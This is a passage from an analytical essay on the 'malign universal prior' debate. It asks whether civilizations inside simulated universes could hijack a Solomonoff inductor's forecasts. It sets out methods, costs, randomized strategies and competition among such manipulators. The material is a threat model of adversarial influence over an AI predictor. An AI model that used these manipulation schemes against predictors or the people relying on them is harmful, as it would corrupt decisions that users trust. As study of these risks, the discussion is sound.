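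Xu's idea that captured universes could be used to capture others suggests a different kind of selection. A civilization that cares about other universes, unlike one that cares only about its own, may spread its values to each universe it wins. Xu thinks that, in the limit, the simplest such civilizations might hold most of the influence over a given version of the prior. But the effect may be small, and it can begin only in a simple universe whose inhabitants already care about other universes for a different reason.

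## Whether a civilization could know enough to act

A civilization that wants to influence an inductor has to choose which bits to write and where. Two critics of Christiano's argument think a civilization could never work this out. Cohen objects that the inhabitants of a program can't discover how the program turns their world into output. Nostalgebraist objects that nobody in a computable universe can compute the universal prior, so nobody there can foresee what a user of the prior would conclude.

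### An output tape that nobody inside can see

Cohen pictures the civilization's universe as patterns on the work tapes of a Turing machine, which the machine reads and rewrites as time passes. The machine prints on a separate output tape that it never reads, so what it prints has no effect on the work tapes. The inhabitants therefore could not find out by experiment what it has printed, or whether it has printed anything.

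In Cohen's example, the machine has two work tapes, an input tape that supplies random bits, and 10 internal states. At each step it reads a 0 or a 1 from each of the three tapes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 80 possible situations. Each situation has an output instruction, which is equally likely to be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". Cohen supposes that the inhabitants know every rule by which the machine changes its work tapes, which amounts to a complete physics. That still leaves 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) equally likely sets of output instructions.

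A civilization can't learn from its physics how the machine produces its output. Even if it discovers that state 7 organizes the large-scale structure of its universe, the output instructions are independent of the other rules, so the machine is no more likely to print something in state 7 than in any other state. A civilization that builds a conspicuous beacon is assuming that what matters inside its universe also affects the output. Each set of output instructions also has an equally likely counterpart that writes the same output with the 0s and 1s swapped. Cohen argues that if the civilization values a 1 as the next bit at 100 units and a 0 at nothing, all its possible actions therefore have the same expected value. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the civilization has no information about the output instructions to reason from.

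He also denied that a sensible civilization would just guess. Someone who can choose between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 takes the 0.9. They don't flip a coin and then act as though the risky option were certain to yield 1. A civilization with good uses for its resources at home should reason the same way.

### Aiming at a whole string

Christiano answered that a manipulator is trying to print the inductor's existing data followed by a 1, rather than a 1 alone.

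Suppose the inductor has received 0100110. The civilization writes 01001101 as a series of high-energy photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies as intended prints 01001101, which fits the data and supports a forecast of 1. A twin program that reads them the other way round prints 10110010, which is wrong from the first bit, so that program drops out of the sum and doesn't support a forecast of 0. If each program has weight w, writing the string adds w to the weight of the continuation the civilization wants and nothing to the other, even though the civilization doesn't know which program describes its world.

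An unrelated output rule could match seven bits by chance, but chance matches favour 1 and 0 equally, and over a million bits they almost never happen. Christiano agreed with Cohen that nobody can raise the share of strings that begin with 1, or do anything else that depends on treating 0 and 1 differently from the start. The inductor's data break that symmetry, but Cohen's claim would still hold for a manipulator that didn't know the data.

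In an earlier exchange, Christiano thought the hardest part of the civilization's job was predicting data streams that depend on exact historical detail, which could make the simulations require a great deal of computation. If the civilization gets a detail wrong, its program no longer fits the real data, so the true prior might be free of manipulators even if the rest of his argument holds. An inductor that only reasons about the prior might still be vulnerable, because it can't tell an exact history from a near copy any better than the civilization can.

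Cohen asked what information about the output tape the civilization would use. Christiano replied that it would use its most probable guesses. Because the same inhabitants live in many machines, their actions change what many of those machines print. They succeed if the machines that print the right string have enough combined weight.

Cohen then found a way the inhabitants could influence the output. If they want it to contain a particular string of 1,000 bits, they can write that string somewhere in their world, and a fairly short rule can copy it to the output. A string that appears nowhere would have to be part of the program. He conceded that he hadn't been quite right to treat them as completely ignorant. But he still thought their control would be very limited and imprecise, however intelligent they were. If they concentrated on imitating a few worlds to make up for this, ours would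 probably not be among them.

### Comparison with a camera

Imprecise control may be enough for a civilization to influence a Solomonoff inductor, because the intended model also depends on an improbable output rule. In Cohen's example, none of the 3⁸⁰ sets of instructions prints exactly what a camera on Earth records, since that takes many extra states.

In an example with made-up numbers, Christiano supposes that 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all output rules read a given camera, while 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. Both fractions are tiny, but the second is 2⁴⁰⁰ times as large. Uncertainty about which signal means 1 halves both fractions, so their ratio stays the same. The civilization must also divide its weight among the inductors it wants to influence. If there are a million equally attractive ones, this reduces its 400-bit advantage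 by about 20 bits.

Christiano used the Game of Life to defend the claim that the simplest rule for reading something a civilization controls is simpler than any rule for reading a camera. If our universe ran on the Game of Life, a recording on Earth would be the magnetization of part of a hard drive, made of vast numbers of cells and moving rapidly through space. A rule for reading the recording would have to locate the drive, track it and interpret its magnetization. A civilization that understood the cells could put the same data in a single cell over successive time steps. It could also use many such channels at once. A thousand equally likely channels that carry the same string have 1,000 times the weight of one, a gain of about 10 bits. Christiano challenged Cohen to name a counterexample.

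The civilization is at a disadvantage because it lives later than the camera makers and in a larger world, with more structures that a rule might pick out. Most output rules are also useless to it because they began printing long before it existed. Cohen thought this would be true of most simple machines that produce life, since a rule that starts printing only once a civilization exists must include a way to detect one. Christiano's candidates for usable rules were those that start extremely late, or that print only under conditions nature never produces, such as a collision at unprecedented energy.

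Cohen's belief that a world's output depends on its most complex features is also a reason to doubt that the output is read from simple, conspicuous sites. He reasoned that a much shorter program could print whatever happens in a simple region, so a program that already predicts well for its length is probably not reading its output from one. This is a good argument about regions that the inhabitants leave alone, but once they copy complicated data into a simple region, a shorter program without inhabitants can't reproduce what is there.

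Christiano and Cohen ended up arguing about whether it is easier to specify a data stream that somebody uses for an important prediction or a pattern that a civilization could engineer. Christiano found it very implausible that the data stream would be simpler. Cohen thought the two might be close, and the largest item in his bit estimates was the civilization's difficulty in guessing the channel. He distinguished channels that a civilization could control from channels that it succeeds in controlling, because a rule may read the right site but in a different format from the one the civilization used. If a site has a million equally natural formats, a civilization that picks one loses 20 bits there and can recover them only by building enough copies to cover the others. Cohen's symmetry therefore doesn't show that acting is pointless, but the format problem could still cancel a lead of a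 few dozen bits.

### Predicting users of an uncomputable prior

Christiano's civilization searches for places where someone uses the universal prior. Nostalgebraist objects that no program can exactly simulate such a place, because the prior is uncomputable. Anyone in a computable universe must be using a substitute. The civilization can therefore study only the substitute, while its output affects the real prior, and nobody has shown that influence over one carries over to the other.

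Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the mathematical difficulty. In general, the prior's forecasts are only limit computable, which means a program can print a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right forecast. But there is no general way to compute how close the latest estimate is. An oracle that supplies the right forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because programs that can consult it form a larger class, and the best predictor for that class makes forecasts the oracle can't compute. Computable substitutes may disagree even in the long run, so the civilization also has to work out which one an inductor uses.

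But much of what a manipulator needs to know has little to do with the prior. Before the users act on any forecast, their sensor readings depend only on the physics of their world, which a program can simulate if that world is computable. Knowing the prior's forecasts wouldn't give the manipulator the influence it wants anyway. Kusum studies hypotheses that copy the inductor's own forecasts at most points and replace them at others. While copying, such a hypothesis gives every bit the same probability as the inductor does, so it gains no weight. If it starts with a trillionth of the weight, it still has about a trillionth when the important decision comes. To dominate the forecast, a manipulator has to predict the data better than the prior as a whole, and it does this by finding out where inductors are and what their sensors record.

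The civilization needs to understand the inductor's method to judge which inductors give its universe a lot of weight and how those inductors' users will respond to a false forecast. A rough understanding may be enough, but this is less likely once the users have acted on many forecasts, because their sensor readings then depend partly on those forecasts.

### A simulation that falls behind

Nostalgebraist's second argument is about time. Suppose the inductor uses a computable method that runs many programs, including the civilization's own. The civilization's simulation then contains several layers:

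1. A program computes the civilization's universe.
2. A computer in that universe simulates the inductor's universe.
3. A machine in the inductor's universe runs many programs.
4. One of them is the program in step 1, and the layers repeat.

Each layer also has to compute irrelevant galaxies and other programs, so the inner copy runs more slowly than the original. Suppose it runs at a thousandth of the speed, and the civilization starts the simulation when its universe is 10 billion years old to find out what the inductor will read from it in year 11 billion. The inner copy reaches that year only after the simulation has run for 11 trillion years, long after the civilization itself has passed it, so the civilization can never use the simulation to look up its next action.

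*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) describes a similar limit, since the total computing power used to simulate each level has to shrink with distance from base reality. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) goes further and argues that no computer can simulate the universe it is in, because the simulated computer would have to simulate itself too, and so on without end. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) concludes instead that our universe can contain a computer that is simulating it if, roughly, a computer can simulate the laws of physics and physics allows us to build any computer.

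The endless nesting is workable if each copy waits before starting the next, since only finitely many copies will have started at any moment. But nostalgebraist's argument depends only on that delay.

The delay is less of a problem than it seems. The two universes share no clock, so the civilization can simulate the inductor's sensor slowly as long as it can use a channel that starts late enough. The civilization also doesn't have to wait to see what its inner copy prints. It can choose its bits, insert them into the simulation at step 4, and see how the inductor responds, which gives the right answer if the civilization then prints those bits. If the inductor only reasons about the civilization, as in Christiano's version, it never runs the program in step 4.

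Nostalgebraist allowed that the civilization might reason ahead of its simulation, for instance by guessing that an inductor which has used a channel once will use it again. Deciding what the channel should contain much later would be far harder, because the civilization would have to forecast the inductor's world over an immense time. A manipulator may therefore be able to copy a sensor and add one false bit at a foreseeable decision, but it probably can't steer a society through a long series of decisions that the simulation hasn't reached.

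### Influencing a committee without simulating it

Both arguments depend on nostalgebraist's more general doubt that one candidate in a search could steer the search. A candidate able to predict the whole search would make it unnecessary, because the searchers could use that candidate instead. Christiano's argument therefore needs a gap between the power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it.

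A commenter replied that such gaps are common. Suppose a government consults ten experts, and one of them wants it to follow her advice. She can guess what makes officials trust an adviser and where her colleagues are weak, and present her case accordingly, without having to replicate the government or the other nine experts.

Someone else objected that the other nine can do the same, so she has to predict their manoeuvres as well as the government's. The first commenter agreed but said this only makes it a game in which everyone moves at once, and people can play such games well. A third participant suggested why the reasoning needn't go on forever. Suppose several people receive different measurements of a pyramid and have to find its volume. Anyone good at geometry can work out which of them have enough information, without modelling their thoughts. A civilization might likewise be able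 to work out what competent manipulators would do from their circumstances alone. The participant called this speculative and knew of no proof.

The expert's case shows that a candidate can influence a search without simulating it. But she has seen how officials treat advice, whereas the civilization has only its theories and simulations of users of the prior. The reply works better for coarse facts, such as whether users trust short programs, than for the details of one inductor's behaviour.

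### Whether small errors stay small

The same commenter defended idealized models. Computer scientists analyze an algorithm's worst case, for example, and correct for the differences when they apply the result to real programs. Theorists could likewise assume that a competent civilization approximates the prior well, and ignore the remaining error.

Nostalgebraist answered that this is safe only in some problems. Applied mathematicians often start with a simple system and add a small effect of size ε. In a regular perturbation problem, the behaviour approaches that of the simple system as ε shrinks. In a singular one, even the tiniest effect makes the behaviour qualitatively different. For example, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has only one solution, 1, when ε = 0. When ε = 0.01 it has two, about 0.99 and −101, and making ε smaller moves the second further from zero but doesn't remove it.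 Nostalgebraist's own example is the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane wing, which takes up almost no space but is crucial to how the wing interacts with the air.

The universal prior may be a singular case because it refers to itself. If the civilization could compute it exactly, the prior inside the simulation would match the one outside, leaving nothing further to study. An approximate prior contains programs whose inhabitants use a coarser approximation, which in turn contains an even coarser one. An error of 1% at each level could grow to the size of the whole quantity after about 100 levels. Nostalgebraist didn't know whether the series converges, and pointed out that the error can't be made arbitrarily small in any case.

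The commenter thought the problem was more likely to be regular, though without much confidence. Some chess programs work well even though they treat moves deep in their search as random, so crude assumptions at the inner levels can be harmless. The commenter also suggested a prior over a finite set of programs that all halt. This prior is computable and could still include universes with clever agents, but the time problem remains. A program in the set can't run every program in the set to completion, because it would have to complete a run of itself as part of its own run.

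Reflective oracles offer a more exact treatment of self-reference. As Kusum explains, such an oracle answers probabilistic questions about programs that consult it, and may answer at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. If a program queries the oracle about its own next bit and then prints the opposite, the oracle can answer so that each bit comes up half the time. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor for a class of programs can itself belong to the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that there is a universal inductor, with Solomonoff's weights, whose hypotheses can include universes containing agents who use that same inductor. Self-reference therefore doesn't make the situation incoherent. But these results apply to agents with an oracle, and don't show how closely a civilization without one could imitate them.

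Another commenter suspected that a civilization could send only random noise through a reflective oracle, because it would be reacting to predictions of its own behaviour. If it cooperated with the predictions instead, the commenter thought, there might be many consistent outcomes and no way to tell which the oracle would select. The defender answered that cutting 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions down to two consistent ones would still convey 99 bits, and that players in ordinary games often have predictable strategies even though each responds to the others. The commenter accepted the point about games, and both agreed that somebody would need to build a proper mathematical model.

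The noise arises when a program acts to falsify a prediction of its own behavior. A manipulator has no reason to do that, because it gains only if the inductor correctly predicts what it will write. While the manipulator copies a sensor whose readings the forecasts don't affect, there is also only one correct output. The difficulty returns when users act on the forecasts and more than one forecast would come true if the inductor made it.

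### Inductors that prefer fast programs

A civilization that could foresee an inductor's behaviour could still influence it only if the inductor gave weight to the civilization's program. As nostalgebraist argues, practical users would penalize slow programs. Deadlines force them to ignore any program that runs for too long, and they may also prefer the faster ones among those they have time to run. The civilization expects people to adopt a method because it is practical, but a practical method would give little or no weight to a program as slow as the civilization's.

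The strength of this argument depends on how heavily users penalize slowness. If they halve a program's weight each time its running time doubles, a civilization's program that takes a million times as many steps as the intended model loses about 20 bits relative to it, which may or may not eliminate its advantage. The intended model is also penalized if it computes a whole universe. A program that models only a typist and the surrounding room might take 10³⁰ steps instead of 10¹²⁰, which saves about 299 bits, but describing a typist probably takes far more bits than that. A mild preference for speed therefore doesn't clearly remove the manipulators. One participant in these discussions reported that researchers regularly treat it as an open question whether a prior that favours speed is also full of manipulators.

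A strict deadline does remove them if the inductor considers only programs it can run to the end. But people don't reason like that. The commenter who defended the idealization pointed to physics, where scientists accept theories that take enormous computation to apply exactly. They use shortcuts to work out what these theories imply, and don't count the length of the full calculation as evidence against them. A civilization has to look for its targets among inductors that treat slow programs the same way.

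## Costs and returns for a civilization rich in resources

To copy an inductor's sensor, a civilization has to find the inductor, simulate its surroundings, choose a channel and build something that can write on it. These steps all use resources that could do some good at home. In 2016 Christiano thought that many civilizations might need very few resources to control the prior, and that they would have plenty of time beforehand to work out how much they stood to gain. He later argued that a civilization could reduce the resources needed much further by acting with only a small probability.

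### What the project consumes

Christiano's story about the civilization with the 22-state physics gives the most detailed account of the resources the project would take. The civilization first needs physics research to find the shortest programs that compute its universe, in many different formal languages, and the simplest ways to read bits out of that universe. It would probably have done most of this research anyway, so only the research on reading out bits is extra.

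The civilization then surveys others by running many historical simulations to learn who uses a version of the prior that favours its own universe, what decisions those users face, and how they connect the prior to their sensors. Christiano imagines a civilization far more sophisticated than ours spending "a billion billion years of effort" on understanding how a breakout might work, and still calls this a tiny fraction of its energies.

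Third, the civilization must choose which strings to write. With enough computing power, it could simulate universes it cares about and keep only the important inductors it found there. Christiano thinks this is probably intractable, in which case the choice becomes a scientific project lasting billions of years.

Finally, the civilization has to write the strings. It might run experiments at energies that nature never reaches, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, force a field at one particular spot to take the right values, or build vast numbers of cameras. Christiano expects it to do many of these things because many would take only a tiny fraction of its resources. It also has to keep going indefinitely, since it can never find out that it has done enough.

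Some channels may be too fast to write on. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of a rule that samples a cell in the Game of Life at every time step. Even though the civilization can work out the string in advance, it may be physically impossible to build a machine that changes the cell that quickly. It would then have to use a slower channel. If the slower sampling rate takes 10 more bits to describe, that channel has about a thousandth of the fast channel's weight.

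Xu suggests that a civilization might need only very small regions of space, because a channel's weight falls exponentially with its complexity. If the simplest usable channel had half the usable weight, the next a quarter, and so on, ten channels would hold 99.9% of it. But the number of channels may double with each extra bit of complexity. Each level of complexity would then have the same total weight, and ten channels would hold very little of the whole. Nobody has counted the channels of any plausible universe, so we don't know which case applies.

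Cohen expected the project to be far more disruptive, because he thought a world's output probably depends on its most complex features. He saw having a lot of influence and leaving the world mostly alone as "in direct opposition". Using even simple sites might have a different drawback, since Christiano noted that the inhabitants might give them a special, almost spiritual significance.

Christiano also compared the project with the cameras it competes against. He tentatively concluded that the civilization would have an overwhelming advantage if it devoted a larger fraction of its universe to manipulation than the inductor's universe devotes to cameras, and did so for a much larger part of its history. Exceeding the cameras' share would take very little material. Ten billion cameras of 100 grams each weigh a billion kilograms, which is less than one part in 10⁴³ of the ordinary matter in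 the observable universe. The comparison leaves out computing, which probably requires more resources than the materials.

### Whether the computing is better spent at home

In 2018 a commenter called X4vier objected to Christiano that the civilization might well prefer to use its computers for something else it wants, such as simulating happy copies of its own members. To influence Solomonoff inductors, it would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find out which ones it cares about and where somebody in them uses Solomonoff induction for a momentous decision. It might also have to simulate its own universe to find a good channel. In return it would get what X4vier called a "pretty measly influence over our beliefs", partly because it has rivals.

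Christiano first replied that the computations don't take many resources in total, because the civilization can run them once and broadcast the result on as many channels as it likes. He thought this would probably also work against an agent whose actions feed into the program, though that was less obvious to him. This case is harder because the right string depends on what the agent does. If the agent makes 20 choices between two options, the civilization has to prepare for about a million different sequences or find a way to read the agent's actions as they come in.

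After X4vier pressed the point, Christiano said that he had been imagining the wrong thing. His reply had been about the resources needed to follow an inductor's world once the civilization has found it, whereas X4vier was also asking about the search. Christiano still thought the task was easy enough, but agreed that the question was complicated and that his post hadn't argued for an answer.

On Xu's less favourable guesses about suitable targets, a civilization that searched blindly, examining decisions at random, would go through about a trillion for each one it kept. Each bit that it gains by concentrating on the right targets doubles the work a blind search would take.

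In another early exchange, Christiano described civilizations that keep guessing at worlds until they hit an interesting one, and he acknowledged that this ignored the limits on their computing. The other participant thought those limits were important. To learn whether a particular starting pattern ever leads to somebody using the prior, a civilization may have to solve something like the halting problem (determining whether a given program ever stops), which no program can solve in every case. The civilization can set a time limit on each simulation, but it will then miss every inductor that appears after the limit.

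The search also gets harder as the inductor's universe gets more complicated. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth lists plentiful, accessible computing among the requirements for Adversaria, and adds that Adversaria would have to run far more simulations if Predictoria weren't simple. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits and about 10⁴⁵ of 150 bits, so a civilization that tried every program in turn might get through the 100-bit programs but never finish the 150-bit ones.

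A sensible civilization could narrow its search by ruling out whole classes of physics that can't support life, and by using what it had learned from one set of simulations to predict the results of others. But Christiano, quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, writes that working out what an inductor will observe is "likely to involve running actual simulations". The civilization probably couldn't predict from theory alone what a particular camera records on a particular afternoon.

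Xu's reply that the cost is mostly fixed applies best to the research. Once a civilization understands how other civilizations develop and define their priors, it can use that knowledge on every target. If the research takes 1,000 stars' worth of resources and there are a million targets, the civilization needs to gain only a thousandth of a star's worth from each target to recover what it spent on research. However, simulating targets in detail takes additional resources for each one.

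### When the exact history matters

Christiano thought the hardest part was predicting data that depend on exact historical detail. Suppose the sensor records the weather in one place. Even a civilization that knows the climate perfectly might be unable to tell whether it rained on a given day without simulating the atmosphere, and everything that disturbed it, in full detail.

A civilization can avoid some of this work by guessing. If a simulation that uses less compute leaves 20 bits of the sensor's record undetermined, with each value equally likely, the civilization's guess is right about one time in a million. It can write different guesses on different channels, but then it divides its weight among them. Either way, it loses about 20 bits. If the inductor's world is deterministic, the intended model loses nothing, because it computes those 20 bits by running the laws of nature for as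 long as necessary. A manipulator with a 10-bit lead over the intended model would therefore lose that lead by guessing about 10 bits of history.

Xu agrees that the burden would grow if the use of the prior in other universes were very sensitive to precise historical data. That sensitivity probably varies by case. A record of the planets' positions would need little simulation, while the noise in a cheap camera might require a nearly complete one.

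### How much a larger universe helps

Christiano suspected that the difficulty of exact simulation didn't matter. Some short programs compute universes so big that simulating ours would be a minor task for their inhabitants. Whether small universes have the resources for the project doesn't matter, as long as some inhabitants of very big ones care about small ones. Xu likewise expects inhabitants of universes with a lot of computing power to find it relatively easy to predict how people in simpler universes will use the prior.

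Counting only the largest 1% of universes by weight would reduce the manipulators' lead by about 6.6 bits. Christiano did not worry about losses of this size. For example, he granted that some civilizations might find it hard to discover a simple model of their own physics, but said this wouldn't matter even if it were true of 90% of them, unless there were many separate obstacles of that kind. Each obstacle that stops 90% of civilizations reduces the lead by about 3.3 bits. Six independent ones would leave one civilization in a million and reduce the lead by about 20 bits, enough to reverse it if it was small.

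X4vier accepted Christiano's replies, but they don't answer the objection as fully as X4vier thought. A civilization in a huge universe can have enough resources for the project and still lose by carrying it out. Suppose the project uses 1,000 stars and gains influence worth 100 stars. A civilization that values every star equally loses 900 stars' worth of value, whether it owns a million or a trillion.

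The richer a civilization with diminishing returns is, the less it loses by giving up a fixed amount of resources. If it values its stars by the logarithm of their number, giving up 1,000 stars out of a trillion matters only a millionth as much as giving up 1,000 out of a million. The value it places on a first foothold in another universe may not shrink as it grows richer. Christiano's reply is therefore strongest for very rich civilizations that have run out of good uses for their computers.

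A larger universe can also make a civilization's output channel harder to find. If a universe is a billion times larger, specifying an arbitrary place in it may take up to 30 more bits. The participant who raised the halting problem suspected that most ways of giving a civilization more computing power would also make its channel harder to find, and wondered whether there was a theorem to that effect. A civilization could avoid the extra bits by using a place that stays easy to describe, such as the point where its universe began, if it can get there.

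### Stopping simulations and reusing the computers

Threatening an inductor can take more computing than copying its sensor, because the simulated copies have to outweigh the real world. Wei Dai's estimate, which he first gave in a comment under Wyeth's *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), involves a trillion simulations in parallel. To keep the example simple, he imagines each one as a full-scale physical reconstruction of Predictoria with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. A trillion Earth-sized planets would have about the mass of three million Suns. A civilization with 10²² stars would be using less than a thousandth of a trillionth of them.

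Adversaria can keep up the threat without continually adding hardware, because it can reuse the computers from simulations it has stopped. If it intervenes after 1,000 different decisions, it needs room for a trillion simulations rather than 1,000 trillion.

Starting each new simulation from an untouched copy of Predictoria could save more computing than hardware could. Suppose Predictoria's history is five billion years long and each intervention takes ten years. Running a trillion simulations from the beginning would take 5 × 10²¹ simulated years. Running the history once, copying the result a trillion times and continuing each copy for ten years would take about 10¹³ simulated years, a reduction by a factor of about 500 million.

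These savings have limits. They mostly apply to simulations that run on computers, because a civilization can copy a computer's state much more easily than it can reset a physical planet. The program that prints an inductor's observations also has to print all of them, starting with the first. If a trillion copies share one recorded past, the program's output rule may need extra bits to read the past from one place and the later observations from another.

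### A model of the gain and the cost

The following model is only an illustration, and none of the participants in the debate proposed it. It describes a civilization that can influence one decision and has no rivals:

Net gain = B × kr / (1 + kr) − rC

B is the value to the civilization of complete control over the decision, discounted for link strength and for how much it values the other universe. C is the project's cost. Both are fractions of the value of everything the civilization has. The odds k are the manipulator's weight divided by the intended model's if the manipulator is certain to act, and r is the probability that it acts. The manipulator's share of the combined weight is then kr / (1 + kr), and the model assumes that the manipulator's gain is proportional to this share.

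Suppose the civilization has a lead of about 10 bits, so k = 1,000. The decision is worth a thousandth of its total wealth (B = 0.001), and the project costs a hundredth (C = 0.01), which is ten times as much. The table gives gains and costs in millionths of that wealth.

| Probability of acting | Share of the weight | Gain | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 99.9% | 999 | 10,000 | −9,001 |
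| 50% | 99.8% | 998 | 5,000 | −4,002 |
| 10% | 99.0% | 990 | 1,000 | −10 |
| 0.9% | 90.0% | 900 | 90 | +810 |
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 500 | 10 | +490 |

A civilization that always acts loses about 0.009 of its wealth, while one that acts with a probability of 0.009 gains about 0.0008. The low probability reduces the lead by about 6.8 bits, which still leaves odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the weight.

The best probability of acting is (√(Bk/C) − 1) / k, with a maximum of 1. It is above zero only if Bk is greater than C, so acting with some probability is worthwhile whenever the project uses resources worth less than k times the decision. A 10-bit lead can justify using resources worth up to about 1,000 times the decision, and a 30-bit lead up to a billion times. With a lead of only one bit, the project in the table wouldn't be worthwhile at any probability.

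A project that only just passes this test brings little influence. If it took resources worth 900 times as much as the decision, a civilization with odds of 1,000 to 1 would do best to act about once in 18,500 times, getting only about 5% of the weight. A civilization that acts as often as is best for it gets more than half of the weight only if Bk is more than 4C, and more than 99% only if Bk is more than 10,000C. Some civilizations might therefore find it worthwhile to act and still leave the intended model with most of the weight.

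At the other extreme, acting with certainty is best only when the decision is worth far more than the resources the project uses, about 1,002 times as much if k = 1,000. Christiano's least resource-intensive methods of writing might meet this condition if the civilization had already done the research for another reason.

The number of decisions matters a great deal. Suppose the same project can influence 100 decisions, each worth 0.001, and the civilization divides its weight equally among them. If it is certain to act, its odds on each decision are 10 to 1, or about 91% of the weight. The total gain is about 0.091, and the cost is still 0.01. The best probability of acting rises from 0.9% to 90%, and acting with certainty is almost as good. This supports Xu's point about fixed costs, as long as simulating the additional targets takes few resources.

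In his story, Christiano mentioned that a civilization would lose only 7 bits by acting with 1% probability, but doubted that it would waste them. His doubt makes sense because a civilization with more weight than it needs for one decision can put the surplus into others, so acting rarely is mainly useful when it has few good targets.

### The dispute over acting rarely

Cohen thought that acting at random couldn't make a bad project good. If a pair of shoes costs $100 and he doesn't want to pay that much, he can buy them with a probability of 1%. He then spends $1 on average, but he gets the shoes only one time in 100. More generally, he didn't see how flipping a coin to choose between two policies could be worth more to him than the better one.

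Christiano agreed that acting less often reduces the manipulator's weight proportionally, but pointed out that its influence doesn't fall in proportion to its weight. With odds of 1,000 to 1, the manipulator has 99.9% of the combined weight. If it halves its probability of acting, the odds become 500 to 1 and it still has 99.8%. Similarly, from the second row of the table to the first, the expected cost falls by half and the gain hardly changes.

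Only someone who buys the shoes gets to wear them, but the inductor makes a single forecast that combines every possible version of the civilization, so versions that do nothing can benefit too. Suppose the civilization flips seven coins and acts only if they all land heads. The prior contains 128 versions of its universe, one for each result, and each has 1/128 of the weight. Only one version spends resources on the project. Since that version has 1/128 of the weight, the manipulator's odds fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 8 to 1, which still gives it almost 89% of the weight in the forecast. The other 127 versions get the forecast they wanted without spending their resources.

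A better comparison would be 100 neighbours who each value a street lamp at $50, when a lamp costs $100 and one lights the whole street. If everybody buys a lamp, each neighbour loses $50. If they draw lots to choose one buyer, each pays $1 on average and gets $50 worth of light. Drawing lots is better than everyone buying or nobody buying.

Cohen's reasoning is nearly right for a manipulator that is far behind. If its odds against the intended model are only 1 to 10, it has 9.1% of the combined weight when it is certain to act and 4.8% when it acts half the time. The resources it uses and the influence it gains then fall by almost the same proportion, as with the shoes. Christiano assumed that manipulators have a large lead, and if they do, he is right about randomizing. He and Cohen disagreed mainly about whether they have such a lead.

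Christiano mentioned that his own argument could fail if there are many other manipulators, or if some other program has much more weight than the intended model. Suppose an honest program has 1,000 times the weight of the intended model. A manipulator with the same weight as the honest program gets about half of the total, and if it acts half as often, it gets only a third.

He also concluded from this argument that anyone who thinks the intended model wins, even though manipulators have a lead of X bits, must believe that civilizations wouldn't act even with a probability of 2⁻ˣ, or about one in 1,000 for a 10-bit lead. Critics could answer that, in the model above, a civilization won't act at any probability if the project costs more than k times what the decision is worth. They might be able to defend this for a 10-bit lead, but it is hard to imagine a high enough cost for the lead of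 hundreds of bits in Christiano's made-up example about cameras.

The coin flips don't have to be truly random. In a deterministic universe, the civilization could do a long calculation on its universe's starting pattern and act only if the result, in binary, ended in seven zeros. Universes with slightly different starting patterns would get different results, so about one in 128 of those that contained such a civilization would act. The strategy depends on the weight being spread over many similar programs and on few of their civilizations using resources to act.

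### Why the civilization has to commit first

Acting with a small probability works only if the civilization carries out the project when the draw selects it to act. In the example with one decision, a civilization expects to gain 0.00081 before the draw. There is a 99.1% chance that it isn't selected and gains 0.0009 without spending anything. If it is selected, it spends 0.01 on a forecast worth at most 0.0009 to it, a loss of about 0.0091.

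Under causal decision theory, a selected civilization should therefore stop. The same is true under evidential decision theory if the civilization takes the result of the draw into account. Going ahead would be evidence that other selected versions also go ahead, which is good news about the forecast, but that news is worth only a tenth of the resources the project would use. In the earlier case, by contrast, later generations could give up 1 unit to keep a commitment and gain 20. An updateless civilization would still go ahead, because the policy as a whole is worthwhile.

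If the inductor can predict that selected civilizations stop, it treats r as zero, and nobody gains anything. Christiano accepted that if the civilization can't influence the inductor's predictions about it, the project "doesn't get off the ground".

A causal civilization could again rely on machinery that its descendants can't turn off. But it has to build the machinery before the draw, in every version of its universe, so it can't reduce that expense by acting rarely. The same is true of any research it needs to estimate B, k and C and choose a sensible probability. In the example, these advance costs cancel the whole benefit if they exceed about 0.0008 of the civilization's wealth, less than a tenth of the cost of the project itself. The civilization should therefore start with an estimate that uses few resources, then hold the draw, and leave the billion billion years of research to the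 few versions that the draw selects.

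## Competition among many manipulators

If one civilization has a reason to influence an inductor's forecast, others probably do too, and they won't all want the same forecast. Each newcomer then gets a smaller share of the influence, perhaps so small that nobody bothers.

### The argument that manipulators cancel out

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* includes competition among manipulators as an objection to Christiano's argument. Manipulators are unlikely to share preferences, so on average as many should push a decision one way as the other. Civilizations can work this out, and those that do will expect very little influence and won't try. If some try anyway, their efforts should still cancel out.

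X4vier objected to Christiano in 2018 that a civilization has many competitors with opposing values, living in universes about as simple as its own, so it would have little influence on the inductor's beliefs even if its project succeeded. This objection doesn't require the competing influences to balance exactly.

Suppose 100 manipulators have equal weight, and half push towards a 1 and half towards a 0. The intended model gives a 1 a probability of 95%, but has only 1% of the total weight. The inductor's forecast is then 0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 95%, or about 50.5%. The manipulators cancel each other's influence, but they still hold 99% of the weight, so the users get a forecast little better than a coin toss.

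A 101st manipulator that pushes towards a 1 raises the manipulators' combined forecast from 50/100 to 51/101, about half a percentage point. Its effect is small because the other 100 have so much combined weight, and it would still be only about one point if they all pushed towards a 0. But if the decision is worth a million stars, half a point is worth about 5,000 stars, which may be more than the project uses.

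The conclusion that nobody will try also undermines itself. If every civilization stays out because it expects rivals, there are no rivals, and the first one to act gets almost complete control. A civilization that decides independently of the others therefore has a reason to act. Civilizations that all reason alike can't exploit each other's absence, because either all of them act or none do. The cancellation argument is strongest when half of these civilizations want one answer to a single yes-or-no decision and half want the other, because one half gains what the other loses and all of them use up resources.

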